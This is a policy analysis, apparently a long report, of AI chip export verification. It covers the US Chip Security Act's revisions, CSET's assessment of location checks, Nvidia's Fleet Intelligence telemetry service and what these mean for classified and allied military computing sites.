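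These motives reinforce one another. A rule that keeps foreign chips out of government buildings protects secrets and guarantees sales to Huawei, and a stronger Huawei improves China's position in the next trade negotiation. For commercial data centres, industrial policy is the best explanation. The security motive is much more credible for military and government facilities, but both motives would lead to the same policy there, so the record cannot show how much each contributed.

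The two motives would lead to different responses if Nvidia offered China a way to inspect the H20's firmware and confirm that it had no hidden functions. A regulator worried only about backdoors would have reason to negotiate the terms of inspection, and might reopen some sensitive sites to the chip if the results were good. A clean result would be of no benefit to a regulator that wanted to protect Huawei's market.

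## The US Chip Security Act and whose chips it covers

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make the Commerce Department require checks on advanced AI chips that leave the United States, in order to catch smuggling. Chinese regulators apparently had this bill in mind when they questioned Nvidia. Commerce would choose the form of the checks, which would cover a chip in an allied ministry's classified data centre but not the same model in a Pentagon data centre in Virginia. Lawmakers have rewritten the bill heavily since 2025. Most of the changes make it easier for a foreign government to accept, though the drafters seem to have been responding to industry's complaints rather than thinking about classified facilities.

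### From a Senate bill to the defence package

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the original *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 8 May 2025. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes and criticises. In late June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding similar text to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

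A measure that might stall alone has a better chance as part of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In the same month, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. The White House opposed all three measures, according to Semafor, while three conservative groups wrote to House leaders demanding that the final bill include them.

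By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the three measures. The last approval they needed came on 3 December from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that this was the first time he had signalled support. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang told Scott's committee at a hearing the same day that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text when Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) described the agreement on 4 December, so the compromise may differ from Huizenga's amendment.

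### What changed between May 2025 and June 2026

Both versions require a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical security measure. This is broader than a hardware-enabled mechanism, since in-person audits may count. Cotton's bill required any mechanism Commerce chose to verify the chip's location. The June amendment requires reliable evidence of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce adds.

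| | May 2025 Senate bill | June 2026 House amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Steps before it | None | Report to Congress within 210 days; draft rules within 270 |
| Methods named | None | On-site audits or inventories, company declarations, pings, or others that Commerce accepts |
| When companies must report | On credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may demand a report whenever a check fails to rule out diversion |
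| Verifying workloads | Commerce must study it | No mention |
| Kill switches and geofencing | No limit | Nothing directs Commerce to require them |
| Physical changes to chips | No limit | Nothing directs Commerce to mandate them for location checks |
| Later additions | Commerce must impose those it finds appropriate | Commerce may impose them |
| Chips in the United States | Outside the export requirement | Outside it, with an express clause |
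| Variation and waiver | No express power | Both, on conditions |

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the old deadline would require location checks by 29 June 2027. Under the new timetable, Commerce would owe Congress a report by 29 July, draft rules by 27 September and a final rule by the end of 2027. Commerce would then have to look for enhancements by the end of 2028 and in each of the next three years. It could impose them up to two years after each assessment, so the last could come as late as the end of 2033. Rehman, who admits to having no legal background, finds these periods far too long and assumes that industry pressure extended them. They are maximums, so Commerce could move faster. The one-year limit for the final rule is also roughly the time that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* allows for the methods it calls near-term.

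The committee's March text required checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires them only so far as they are consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress. A commerce secretary who recommended weak checks would have little duty to impose stronger ones.

One of the amendment's methods is "attestation", a periodic declaration by a company that all its chips are accounted for. It is unrelated to remote attestation, which comes from the chip itself. The ping method works through a trusted landmark server and relies on software or firmware. Commerce decides which method applies, and no chip needs all of them.

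The June amendment's narrower purpose may matter more to a government with secret facilities than the list of methods, because a ministry can prove that its chips have not gone to China without revealing which buildings they are in. Cotton's bill required an exporter to report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the location on its licence. The amendment covers only whether the chip has gone to a forbidden country. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the aim similarly, saying that each exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

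### Workload checks, kill switches and new hardware

Besides location verification, Cotton's bill required Commerce and the Pentagon to examine "workload verification methods" within a year. These would check what kind of computing a chip was doing. The two departments also had to study ways to change how a chip functioned if someone had acquired it illicitly, which comes close to a kill switch. The mechanisms could serve any national security or foreign policy objective that the commerce secretary considered appropriate. If Commerce judged an additional mechanism appropriate, it had two more years to require it.

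That was the public text of the bill when China summoned Nvidia in July 2025. A foreign official reading it had reason to think that location checks would be only the first stage, and that the US government might later want to know what exported chips were computing or to be able to interfere with them.

The June amendment drops the studies of workload verification and of altering illicit chips, as well as the open-ended foreign policy purpose. Commerce must still examine ways to prevent tampering, along with "any other method" it considers appropriate against unauthorised use, which could include workload verification. The opening assessment also covers chips that someone has illegally "accessed", and a location check cannot detect remote access, such as a Chinese company renting time on a server in Malaysia.

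The clause on kill switches does not expressly forbid Commerce from requiring them. It provides only that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The same wording applies to mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. Another clause in the same list preserves the department's existing powers under export control law. A court might still decide that Congress meant to rule kill switches out, but a defence ministry that expects to run its chips for years would want firmer wording.

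The rule on hardware has the same form and covers only location verification. The Act would not instruct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the chip, such as the 5G radio that Rajaraman and colleagues proposed. This would spare manufacturers a redesign and operators of secure rooms a transmitter. But the checks would then depend on firmware and software updates, which are the hardest parts for a host to inspect.

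### Chips inside the United States

In both versions, the requirement begins when a company exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. Delivery from an American distributor to an American intelligence agency is none of these. The June amendment adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply its rules to covered chips "in the United States". This clause is as weakly worded as the kill-switch clause, but the wording matters less here because the main provisions give Commerce no power over domestic chips.

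The exclusion is weak evidence of how the US government judges the risk that location checks pose to its own secrets. Export law normally governs goods that leave the country, and nothing in the amendment suggests that anyone considered the checks too dangerous for the Pentagon. The exclusion applies to universities as well as intelligence agencies. Even so, an allied government could fairly point out that Washington would be asking it to accept checks that no facility in the United States has to accept.

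The exclusion might also protect American agencies less than it appears to. If Nvidia met the requirement through firmware that it shipped to every customer, the same code would reach classified American data centres, where security officers would have to vet it even if it were switched off.

The rules also apply only to chips and computers designed or marketed for data centres, and they exclude central processing units and most network switches. A graphics processor made for a vehicle or an aircraft may therefore be exempt even if its use is military, while a ministry's server hall is covered.

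### Allied military and classified sites

The June amendment does not expressly exempt allied armed forces or classified facilities. A defence ministry in London or Tokyo that buys covered chips is a foreign customer like any other. The verification it would have to accept depends on the method Commerce assigns to it, and the three named methods would affect it differently.

Pings would be useless behind an air gap, and a site with supervised connections would have to let them through. On-site audits look more promising. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, presents them as a way of protecting "offline deployments like air-gapped data centers". But the amendment refers only to "periodic on-site audits or inventories" and does not specify who carries them out. This matters because a count by the ministry's own cleared staff would disclose almost nothing beyond a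 number, while a visit by American officials would bring foreigners into the building.

Rehman objects to the word "periodic" for a different reason. People who know when auditors are coming can move incriminating items beforehand, so Rehman wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. This makes sense for a suspected smuggler, but such visits would be the hardest kind for a classified facility to accept, because its staff need time to clear the visitor and cover whatever the visitor should not see.

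Company declarations seem designed for American cloud providers. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, or be a subsidiary of a company that does, and must certify continuous and secure control over the operation, repair and disposal of the chips. An American company running a classified cloud for an ally could probably meet that condition, but the ally would have a foreign supplier supervising every repair. Commerce may also accept a declaration from any other entity it considers reliable, possibly including the ministry itself. The text is unclear about what such an entity would have to certify, since the condition about control mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries.

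The commerce secretary's power to vary mechanisms "by geographical region and by party" could help an allied defence ministry most. Commerce could let the Polish defence ministry file a signed inventory once a year while a commercial data centre in the same city had to answer pings every day. The secretary must weigh national security interests, foreign policy objectives and the risk of diversion, and a close ally's armed forces should do well on all three. But the choice is entirely the secretary's, so a ministry would have no right to the lighter treatment, and a later administration could withdraw it during an unrelated dispute.

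The waiver is less useful than it sounds. Commerce may waive any requirement after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy, but the amendment joins its conditions with "and":

1. The mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness.
2. They are inconsistent with US national security interests.
3. Existing export powers have not dealt adequately with a large enough supply of foreign chips that escape the rules.

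The drafters evidently had Huawei in mind, and a secret facility in Norway would meet the third condition only by coincidence. Commerce must also give congressional committees 30 days' written notice with a detailed quantitative analysis, and few governments would want that document to be about their classified data centre. A general waiver could conceivably include allied military sites, but Commerce could get the same result more simply by varying the mechanism.

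The reporting requirements could also cause trouble for a secure site. Cotton's bill required licence holders to report credible information that something was wrong. The newer text lets Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country, after a reasonable time for checking or repairs. A chip's failure to respond would then be reportable, so if Commerce mistakenly required pings from an air-gapped site, every chip there could be reported.

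The other provision, in both versions, would allow Commerce to keep a register of each covered chip's location and current user. Under the 2025 text, Commerce could demand this information only from people with export authorisations. The June amendment would extend the demand to anyone involved in, among other things, a chip's design, sale, distribution, oversight or physical security. If applied without exceptions, the register would show the US government where its allies keep their military AI chips and how many they have, which would make it a valuable target for foreign spies. The amendment would have Commerce consult on how companies should share information securely. Its stronger duty, to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, applies only to the later enhancements.

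Commerce must also explain how the rules can work in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, which may limit what data can leave the country, and must offer flexibility where those laws require it. The provision does not mention secrecy laws, but an allied government could reasonably ask for the same flexibility for its secrecy laws during the consultation on the draft rules.

### American bases abroad

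The United States also operates computers at bases, embassies and intelligence stations abroad, which the June amendment does not mention. The amendment uses the definition of "export" in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which includes sending an item out of the United States in any manner. On a literal reading, sending an Air Force server from Virginia to Germany is an export. The clause on domestic chips does not cover the server, because a base in Germany is not in the United States in the ordinary sense.

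The drafters presumably did not intend to make the Air Force prove to Commerce that its servers had not been smuggled to China. Commerce could settle this in the final rule by treating the US armed forces as a separate party and accepting their internal inventories. It could also recognise the Defense Department as a reliable entity for declarations. Unlike Cotton's bill, the amendment requires Commerce to consult the defence secretary when it sets the first requirement, so the Pentagon could ask for either approach.

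Shared facilities are a harder case. If American and Japanese officers used the same servers on a base near Tokyo and the Americans later handed them over, that change of user within Japan could be an in-country transfer. The servers would then come under the rules even if the original shipment had special treatment. The Japanese side would need to know this before accepting them.

### CSET's assessment of location checks

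In September 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, a detailed assessment by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of whether location verification is worth having. CSET also produced McFaul and Bresnick's work on Chinese military procurement. *Tracking AI Chips* judges methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concludes that pings and physical inspections are the most feasible. It recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up suspicious results.

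CSET rates pings as more robust than other ways of locating a chip electronically, and than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in. Pings also cost less than physical inspections in the long run and cope better as the number of chips grows. This ranking is inconvenient for classified facilities because pings and physical inspections are the two methods CSET prefers, and only physical inspections work behind an air gap.

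On cost, the report describes deployment as "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than an earlier IAPS study that found software-based checks feasible and "relatively cheap". Both may be right, because IAPS was describing the software solution, while CSET's preferred scheme also needs inspectors and an organisation to run the servers. Inspecting allied military sites may be affordable even if inspecting the whole market is too expensive, because there are far fewer of them.

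CSET expects the system to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but not to prove where every chip is. It argues that the shortcomings of location checks limit their net value and have received too little attention. One limit is accuracy. An error of about 100 kilometres could make it unclear whether a chip is in a data centre in northern Vietnam or across the border in China.

Another weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the key it uses to sign its replies, as Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* points out. The paper proposes recognising each GPU by the peculiarities of its hardware instead, and this method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. The ping system would be least reliable against governments, whose cheating would matter most, because a state laboratory has time,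 good equipment and permanent possession of the chip, whereas a smuggler may have only some of these.

A ministry might agree to pings because they seem less intrusive than visits, and then find that it has agreed to visits as well. When pings are paired with inspections, someone has to investigate a strange result, and that could mean a visit from an American inspector. The ministry could negotiate who investigates beforehand, for example by having its own government's inspectors do it and report the outcome.

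CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be and check that it is there, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls within the Commerce Department, the chip designers, or trusted third parties. For the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports, CSET recommends an independent operator certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest.

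An independent operator would address part of a foreign ministry's worry, because Nvidia would no longer control the servers that receive the data. The data would still be within American reach if the operator were an American company. An operator in the host country would be easier to accept, and CSET's recommendation does not obviously exclude one, provided that BIS certified it. The database of intended locations would remain a valuable target whoever held it.

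CSET suggests starting with a flexible rule that lets each responsible company choose its method. After a trial period, BIS could mandate the methods that worked best or leave the choice open. The flexible stage would suit sensitive sites. If BIS then required pings for everyone, those sites would need an exception under the power to vary mechanisms, so an ally would do well to secure one before the trial ended.

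### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a Newsroom America article that draws on an MIT Technology Review report. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told the magazine that Nvidia had been far more confident in private. He said that when technical safeguards came up, its representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this".

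Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also reports Foster's statement that Nvidia never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. A co-sponsor's recollection of a private conversation is not strong evidence on its own, but it fits what Nvidia has done. The company has confirmed that it is developing location software and now requires some overseas cloud companies to run it. "Infeasible" is therefore hard to defend for a commercial data centre with an internet connection. "Untested" is fairer, because a check that works for willing customers may fail against people who are paid to defeat it. Neither Foster's account nor the association's phrase addresses disconnected facilities, where the feasible methods are organisational and can be assessed without Nvidia.

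Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking cannot work at scale and that location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore may be serving an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. The point about context is correct, but it shows that location checks do not address remote access, not that they fail to detect smuggling. The AI Overwatch Act includes separate language on remote access. The point about scale is weaker against the June amendment, because periodic checks would satisfy it without real-time tracking.

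The shortage of enforcement staff is a more practical constraint. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as so short of resources that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible. Location pings appeal to BIS because they need few people. Cleared inspectors who can enter allied military sites would be scarce and expensive, so BIS would probably be glad to accept an ally's own declaration for those sites and send its staff where smuggling is more likely.

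### The dispute over security

Critics also worry that the checks could damage trust in American products. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether such measures would preserve that trust, and whether controls inside a product can replace institutions that enforce the law. China's reaction to the H20 suggests that the concern about trust is reasonable, although Beijing had other motives for keeping American chips out.

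Supporters reply that critics confuse a location check with surveillance. The CAIS Action Fund says that ping software would only confirm a chip's approximate region and would not let anyone see which models the chip is training, what data it processes or what computations it runs. This is an accurate description of the ping itself, but the traffic could still reveal a classified site's size and network address. The software would also be new code that communicates with systems outside the facility. The bill's sponsors take the risk of new vulnerabilities seriously enough that both versions require Commerce to study whether later mechanisms could introduce them.

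The group also says that companies, not the government, would prove where chips are. That may be true in routine cases, but the June amendment lets Commerce verify ownership and location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate", which leaves room for the government to check for itself. A ministry's lawyers would give that clause more weight than any advocate's summary.

The supporters' best argument about privacy is that companies such as Nvidia already collect operating data on their customers that are far more invasive than a rough location, and that chip operators routinely track the power consumption and temperature of their hardware. A commercial customer who already shares such data loses little by adding a location, but for a classified facility that sends its supplier nothing, even an approximate location would be a first disclosure.

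## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, from optional to required

Nvidia gathers operating data of this kind through Fleet Intelligence, a free service built to monitor its data-centre chips for problems such as overheating. The service was optional for most of its first year. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require it for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are specialised cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. They can rent servers to their own country's armed forces, so Fleet Intelligence could report on military computing.

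### What the software collects and what the chip signs

Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* guide describes Fleet Intelligence as an agent, which is a small program on each of the customer's servers, and a service that Nvidia hosts. The agent reads each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory use and error codes. According to the list Nvidia (2026) published with the agent's code, it also tracks the server's processor, disk and network usage, and the containers (packaged programs) running on it.

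The operator sees the results on a web dashboard. According to *Inventory*, a page of Nvidia's manual for the service, clicking a machine's name shows its operating system and driver versions, graphs of its utilisation, temperature and power use, and alerts for issues such as faults, low disk space and security. A new server appears in the list within about five minutes of enrolling.

In its technical post of May 2026, Nvidia describes a chip signature only for Fleet Intelligence's integrity check, a form of remote attestation that runs daily or on demand. A separate Nvidia server checks the signed report and sends Fleet Intelligence a pass or a fail. The other readings come from software on the server that houses the chip, so a dishonest operator could alter them before sending them.

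The integrity check also works only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200. According to Nvidia's installation guide, it applies only to systems with confidential-computing mode switched off. That mode protects a tenant's data from the company running the server, so the verifier has weaker evidence about tenants who use it to keep their work secret.

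### How the service establishes location

The dashboard groups servers by "compute zone", a label that the operator supplies when enrolling each machine. The label alone doesn't prove where a server is, because the operator could label it "Kuala Lumpur" and install it in Shenzhen.

Signal delay is supposed to provide the independent check. An Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location by timing its communications with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services do. The result could indicate which country a chip is in, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), which carries the Reuters report. EconoTimes also mentions signal delay in its account of the November requirement.

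Neither Nvidia's technical post nor *Usage*, Nvidia's command guide for the agent, describes this timing check or gives the positions of the timing servers, the margin of error or the consequences of a slow reply. *Usage* does list an address for fetching nonces among the settings the agent stores when it enrols. A fresh nonce and a signed reply are most of what a ping-based check needs, so Nvidia may use the integrity check for timing as well. If it does, the timing evidence would be much weaker for Hopper chips, because their replies would carry no such signature.

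Nvidia runs the servers that the software sends data to, at least in the version an Nvidia official described. CSET recommended an independent operator to avoid this arrangement.

### Who can read the data, and whether the software can act

The agent streams its readings to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer views them and Nvidia's software analyses them. Nvidia also plans to collect anonymous fault data from all the machines that use the service and train failure-prediction models on it. The technical post does not specify who at Nvidia can open an individual customer's records or how long the company keeps them.

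The agent can report data, but Nvidia says it is read-only and doesn't change a server's configuration. The company told Reuters that the service gives it no way to control enrolled systems remotely.

Customers can establish fairly well what data the agent sends, but not what Nvidia does with it afterwards. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can read and modify it, and the agent can write its output to a local file for an engineer to inspect. The published code does not include the service that receives the data. The agent also needs a package of Nvidia's GPU management software whose name ends in "proprietary", and it relies on chip firmware that is mostly closed.

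The agent is read-only as currently written, but installing it requires administrator rights, and malicious code slipped into an update could use those rights to do much more. A careful host would review the changes in each version and build it from the published source. Nvidia's drivers pose the same risk, and the host can read less of their source code.

### From dashboard to export control

In its December 2025 announcement, Nvidia called the software an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and wrote about power budgets, hot spots and failing parts. It did not mention smuggling, although Reuters had reported the day before that the software could help prevent it. Nvidia also had a product page for a service called GPU Health with the same functions.

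Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available on 11 May 2026, after trials with customers that included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. The first reported pressure to enrol came in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official Nvidia cloud partners. Registration remained optional for providers that did not want that status.

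In its 30 November release, Nvidia extended the obligation to non-US neoclouds in general. The company now described the service as a secure tool that customers can use to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". It also promised to continue "post-shipment verifications at customer sites". Mollman reports that the next day House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than eleven hours as part of an investigation into national security concerns about Nvidia's business dealings.

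Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the number was growing. That is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Nvidia says it runs in its own cloud, and it includes chips whose owners enrolled voluntarily before enrolment was required. Nvidia gave no total for the chips it has sold to neoclouds, so the share of them that the software covers is unknown.

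Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date for the rule, no list of covered models and no penalty for companies that refuse. Nvidia's release also leaves open whether BIS will receive the data outside audits. Under its wording, the customer proves location to the government, but Nvidia holds a copy of the same records and must obey American law. The pending Chip Security Act could give the Commerce Department another way to demand them.

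### Who is left out

The requirement does not cover American neoclouds, but Nvidia has not said whether "non-US" refers to the location of a company's headquarters or of its data centres. If it refers to headquarters, an American company could run a data centre in Norway without enrolling it, while a Norwegian company would have to enrol its servers in Texas.

The release does not mention large general cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are American in any case. Nvidia also did not define "neocloud", so it is unclear whether the term covers a national telephone company that rents out GPUs alongside its other services.

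Nvidia also did not mention governments that own their chips. A ministry that buys servers for its own use is not a neocloud in the ordinary sense of the word, because it does not rent out capacity. A state-backed company that sells computing to paying customers probably is one. The on-site checks could apply more widely than the software, since Nvidia referred to "customer sites" without limiting them to neoclouds. A defence ministry could therefore avoid having to run the software and still be asked to allow a visit.

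For machines without network access, the agent has an offline mode that writes readings to a file for a set period, but Nvidia has not said whether such a file would satisfy the requirement.

### A cloud company that rents to its own defence ministry

Suppose a European neocloud owns 2,000 Blackwell GPUs and rents 512 of them, in 64 servers, to its country's defence ministry. Suppose also that Nvidia requires the company to enrol its fleet, with no exception for sensitive tenants. The agent would then report on the ministry's servers as it does on all the others.

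| Data sent to Nvidia | What an adversary with access could infer |
|---|---|
| Enrolled servers and their group labels | How much capacity the ministry rents, if the company groups servers by customer |
| Utilisation and power use over time | When a large project starts and ends, and whether work surges during a crisis |
| Network usage | Whether the servers are training one model together or doing separate jobs |
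| Driver and operating system versions | Which known flaws to try |
| Errors and alerts | Which machines are failing, and how quickly staff repair them |
| Site label and connection details | The country, and perhaps the building |

The utilisation graphs reveal the most. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second per chip, 512 GPUs can perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a month. If the graphs show nearly full use for thirty days, an analyst can conclude that the ministry has probably trained a model, and can put an upper limit on its size.

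Nvidia says that the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, which would exclude the ministry's documents and the models it trains. But the agent also monitors containers, and the published summary does not specify what it records about them. A spy would learn more from a container named "submarine-sonar-v3" than from a year of temperature readings. The company's engineers could find out what the agent records by reading the source code.

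The ministry may worry more about who receives the data than about any single reading. It chose the cloud company and can write secrecy into their contract. But it may have no agreement with Nvidia about this data, and an American auditor might ask for the records without knowing, or needing to know, that the tenant is a defence ministry. If the ministry rents whole servers and runs its own operating system on them, the agent has to run inside that system, and the ministry can refuse to install it. If the cloud company manages the servers, the ministry might never learn that the agent is there.

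Cutting the 64 servers off from outside networks would stop the stream at once. Nothing Nvidia has published suggests that the chips would stop working, so the problem would fall to the cloud company, which would have 512 GPUs missing from its inventory and Nvidia asking about them. The company would need an agreement with Nvidia before disconnecting the servers, perhaps with an on-site count in place of the software.

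Exporting data on a delay would be less intrusive. In offline mode the agent writes plain CSV or JSON files, which the ministry's security officers could read line by line, trim and release a month later. Operators can also switch off individual components of the monitoring, according to the command guide. An investigator looking for smuggled chips has little use for temperatures and might accept a bare inventory. But a month-old file cannot support a timing check, and the guide does not specify whether offline output includes the signed measurements, without which the investigator would largely have to take the ministry's word for what the file contains.

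If the ministry bought the chips itself, Nvidia's rule as worded would not cover it. But the ministry would then need a building, power and staff, and it presumably rented chips to avoid that. The exemption might not last, since the Chip Security Act would apply to exported chips whether the buyer is a cloud company or a ministry.

The ministry could also switch suppliers. Renting from a large American cloud company would avoid the neocloud requirement, but it would give control of the servers to a company that must obey American law, a much bigger concession than sending temperature readings. Buying AMD's chips would also avoid Nvidia's rule, though probably not the pending law. For an allied ministry that mainly wants to hide the pace of its work, a delayed inventory looks like the best compromise, if Nvidia and BIS accept it.

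### Early reactions

One early response came from International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm that sells Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and set up a regional hub in Malaysia. In an interview for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the firm's Richard Rudometkin said it would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs: "by all means, we're going to do it".

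Rudometkin was less happy about the American licensing rules introduced earlier in November. The rules require companies to get a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, countries that BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". He supported safeguards against smugglers but worried about "vilifying an entire region", because honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements. Governments in those countries could make a stronger version of the same complaint, because an American agency has singled them out by name and an American company now plans to monitor their cloud providers.

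In Europe, Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) opened by remarking that Nvidia's control over its GPUs would no longer stop at the border. The remark resembles the objection in the Fudan University paper about the "traceable reach" of American regulators, although the French article then describes the tool neutrally.

A reseller's willingness to enrol is weak evidence of what a defence ministry would accept. Rudometkin's customers may get no chips at all if they refuse, and their operating data have modest intelligence value. State-backed buyers in the Gulf or Asia would face a similar choice for their commercial data centres. Their decision could change if the same buildings also housed computing for their security services.

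### What changed in Nvidia's position

Fleet Intelligence is consistent with Nvidia's August 2025 statement against kill switches and backdoors, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia announced the service publicly, customers can read the agent's code, and the software has no function for stopping a chip. An operator can end the data export with one command, which deletes the agent's credentials.

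The promise of choice has held up less well. Reber defended Nvidia's monitoring tools on the grounds that customers knew about them and consented to them. A non-US neocloud will still know about the agent, but its consent will mean less once Nvidia makes the agent compulsory. Bloomberg's reporters described the November measures as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That fairly describes the company's politics, but Nvidia has been more consistent on the technology, since it was already demonstrating location software privately in 2025 while arguing against remote shutdown.

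Nvidia's leverage over a neocloud that refuses the software is commercial. Nvidia could withhold partner status, as it reportedly does in Southeast Asia, or decline to sell the neocloud its next generation of chips, though it has not announced either as a penalty under the new rule. The neocloud would then fall behind its competitors over a year or two, but its existing GPUs would keep running. This difference from a kill switch matters to a defence ministry because it could keep using its existing computers during a war.

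## How the US government treats outside control in its own computers

The Chip Security Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, so American agencies' purchasing rules and disputes with suppliers are better evidence of how they would react if an outsider wanted to check or restrict their machines. The Defense Department wants computers that can prove what software they run, as long as its own staff do the checking. It is much warier of suppliers that keep some influence over a system after delivery, and in 2026 it applied that view to an American company.

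### The processor beneath the operating system

Most Intel chipsets since 2008 have contained a small second computer called the Management Engine. It has its own processor and software, runs beneath Windows or Linux, and lets companies repair and control office PCs remotely. Researchers at the security company Positive Technologies analyzed it in 2017 and described the danger in *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*. The engine sits in the chip that carries almost all traffic between the main processor and other devices, so anyone who ran their own code on the engine could take over the whole machine.

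Owners cannot simply remove Intel's Management Engine (ME), because the computer needs it to start, and they cannot read most of its firmware. The project behind ME Cleaner, a tool that partly disables the engine, calls it "an irremovable environment with an obscure signed proprietary firmware", as quoted in The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017).

In August 2017 Dmitry Sklyarov, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies announced they had found an undocumented setting in Intel's Management Engine. If one bit in a configuration file is changed from 0 to 1, the engine stops running after it has prepared the hardware and let the main processor start. Intel had labelled the bit HAP, for High Assurance Platform, a security programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA).

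In a statement quoted by Notebookcheck, Intel said it had made the change "at the request of equipment manufacturers in support of their customer's evaluation" of the government programme. Intel had tested the setting only to a limited extent and did not officially support it. It did not name the customer, which could have been an agency or a contractor, or say whether anyone later bought computers with the engine switched off. The Register remarked that the NSA might want a way to disable a risky feature, which is a plausible motive. But Intel's statement establishes only that somebody wanted to evaluate the option, not that the NSA had obtained a private way to switch off a component that everyone else had to keep.

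The setting also does less than the nickname "kill switch" implies. In *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a message to a mailing list for firmware developers, Pearson (2017) objected that the engine was "limited but NOT disabled" and that attackers could still exploit the parts that kept running. Pearson added that owners cannot fully remove AMD's equivalent either.

Intel changed a closed component because a customer in a government programme wanted to test the computer without it. A foreign defence ministry could ask Nvidia for a similar change, such as location firmware that stops running after the chip has started. A verifier would call that a loophole. The chip's signed attestation report could address this by including the setting, so that the verifier knew which chips had stopped reporting their location by agreement and could count those in person.

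### Security chips that report to the department

The Defense Department also requires a component that reports on the computer it is in. The department's main cybersecurity instruction, *DoDI 8500.01* (2014), tells offices to buy new computers, from servers to phones, with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) if its technical security guides require one for that kind of device and the technology is available. The NSA's *CSI Procurement Acceptance Testing Guide* describes the TPM as a small security coprocessor, which may be a separate chip or part of another one. Servers often come without a TPM, so the NSA advises buyers to specify one in the order.

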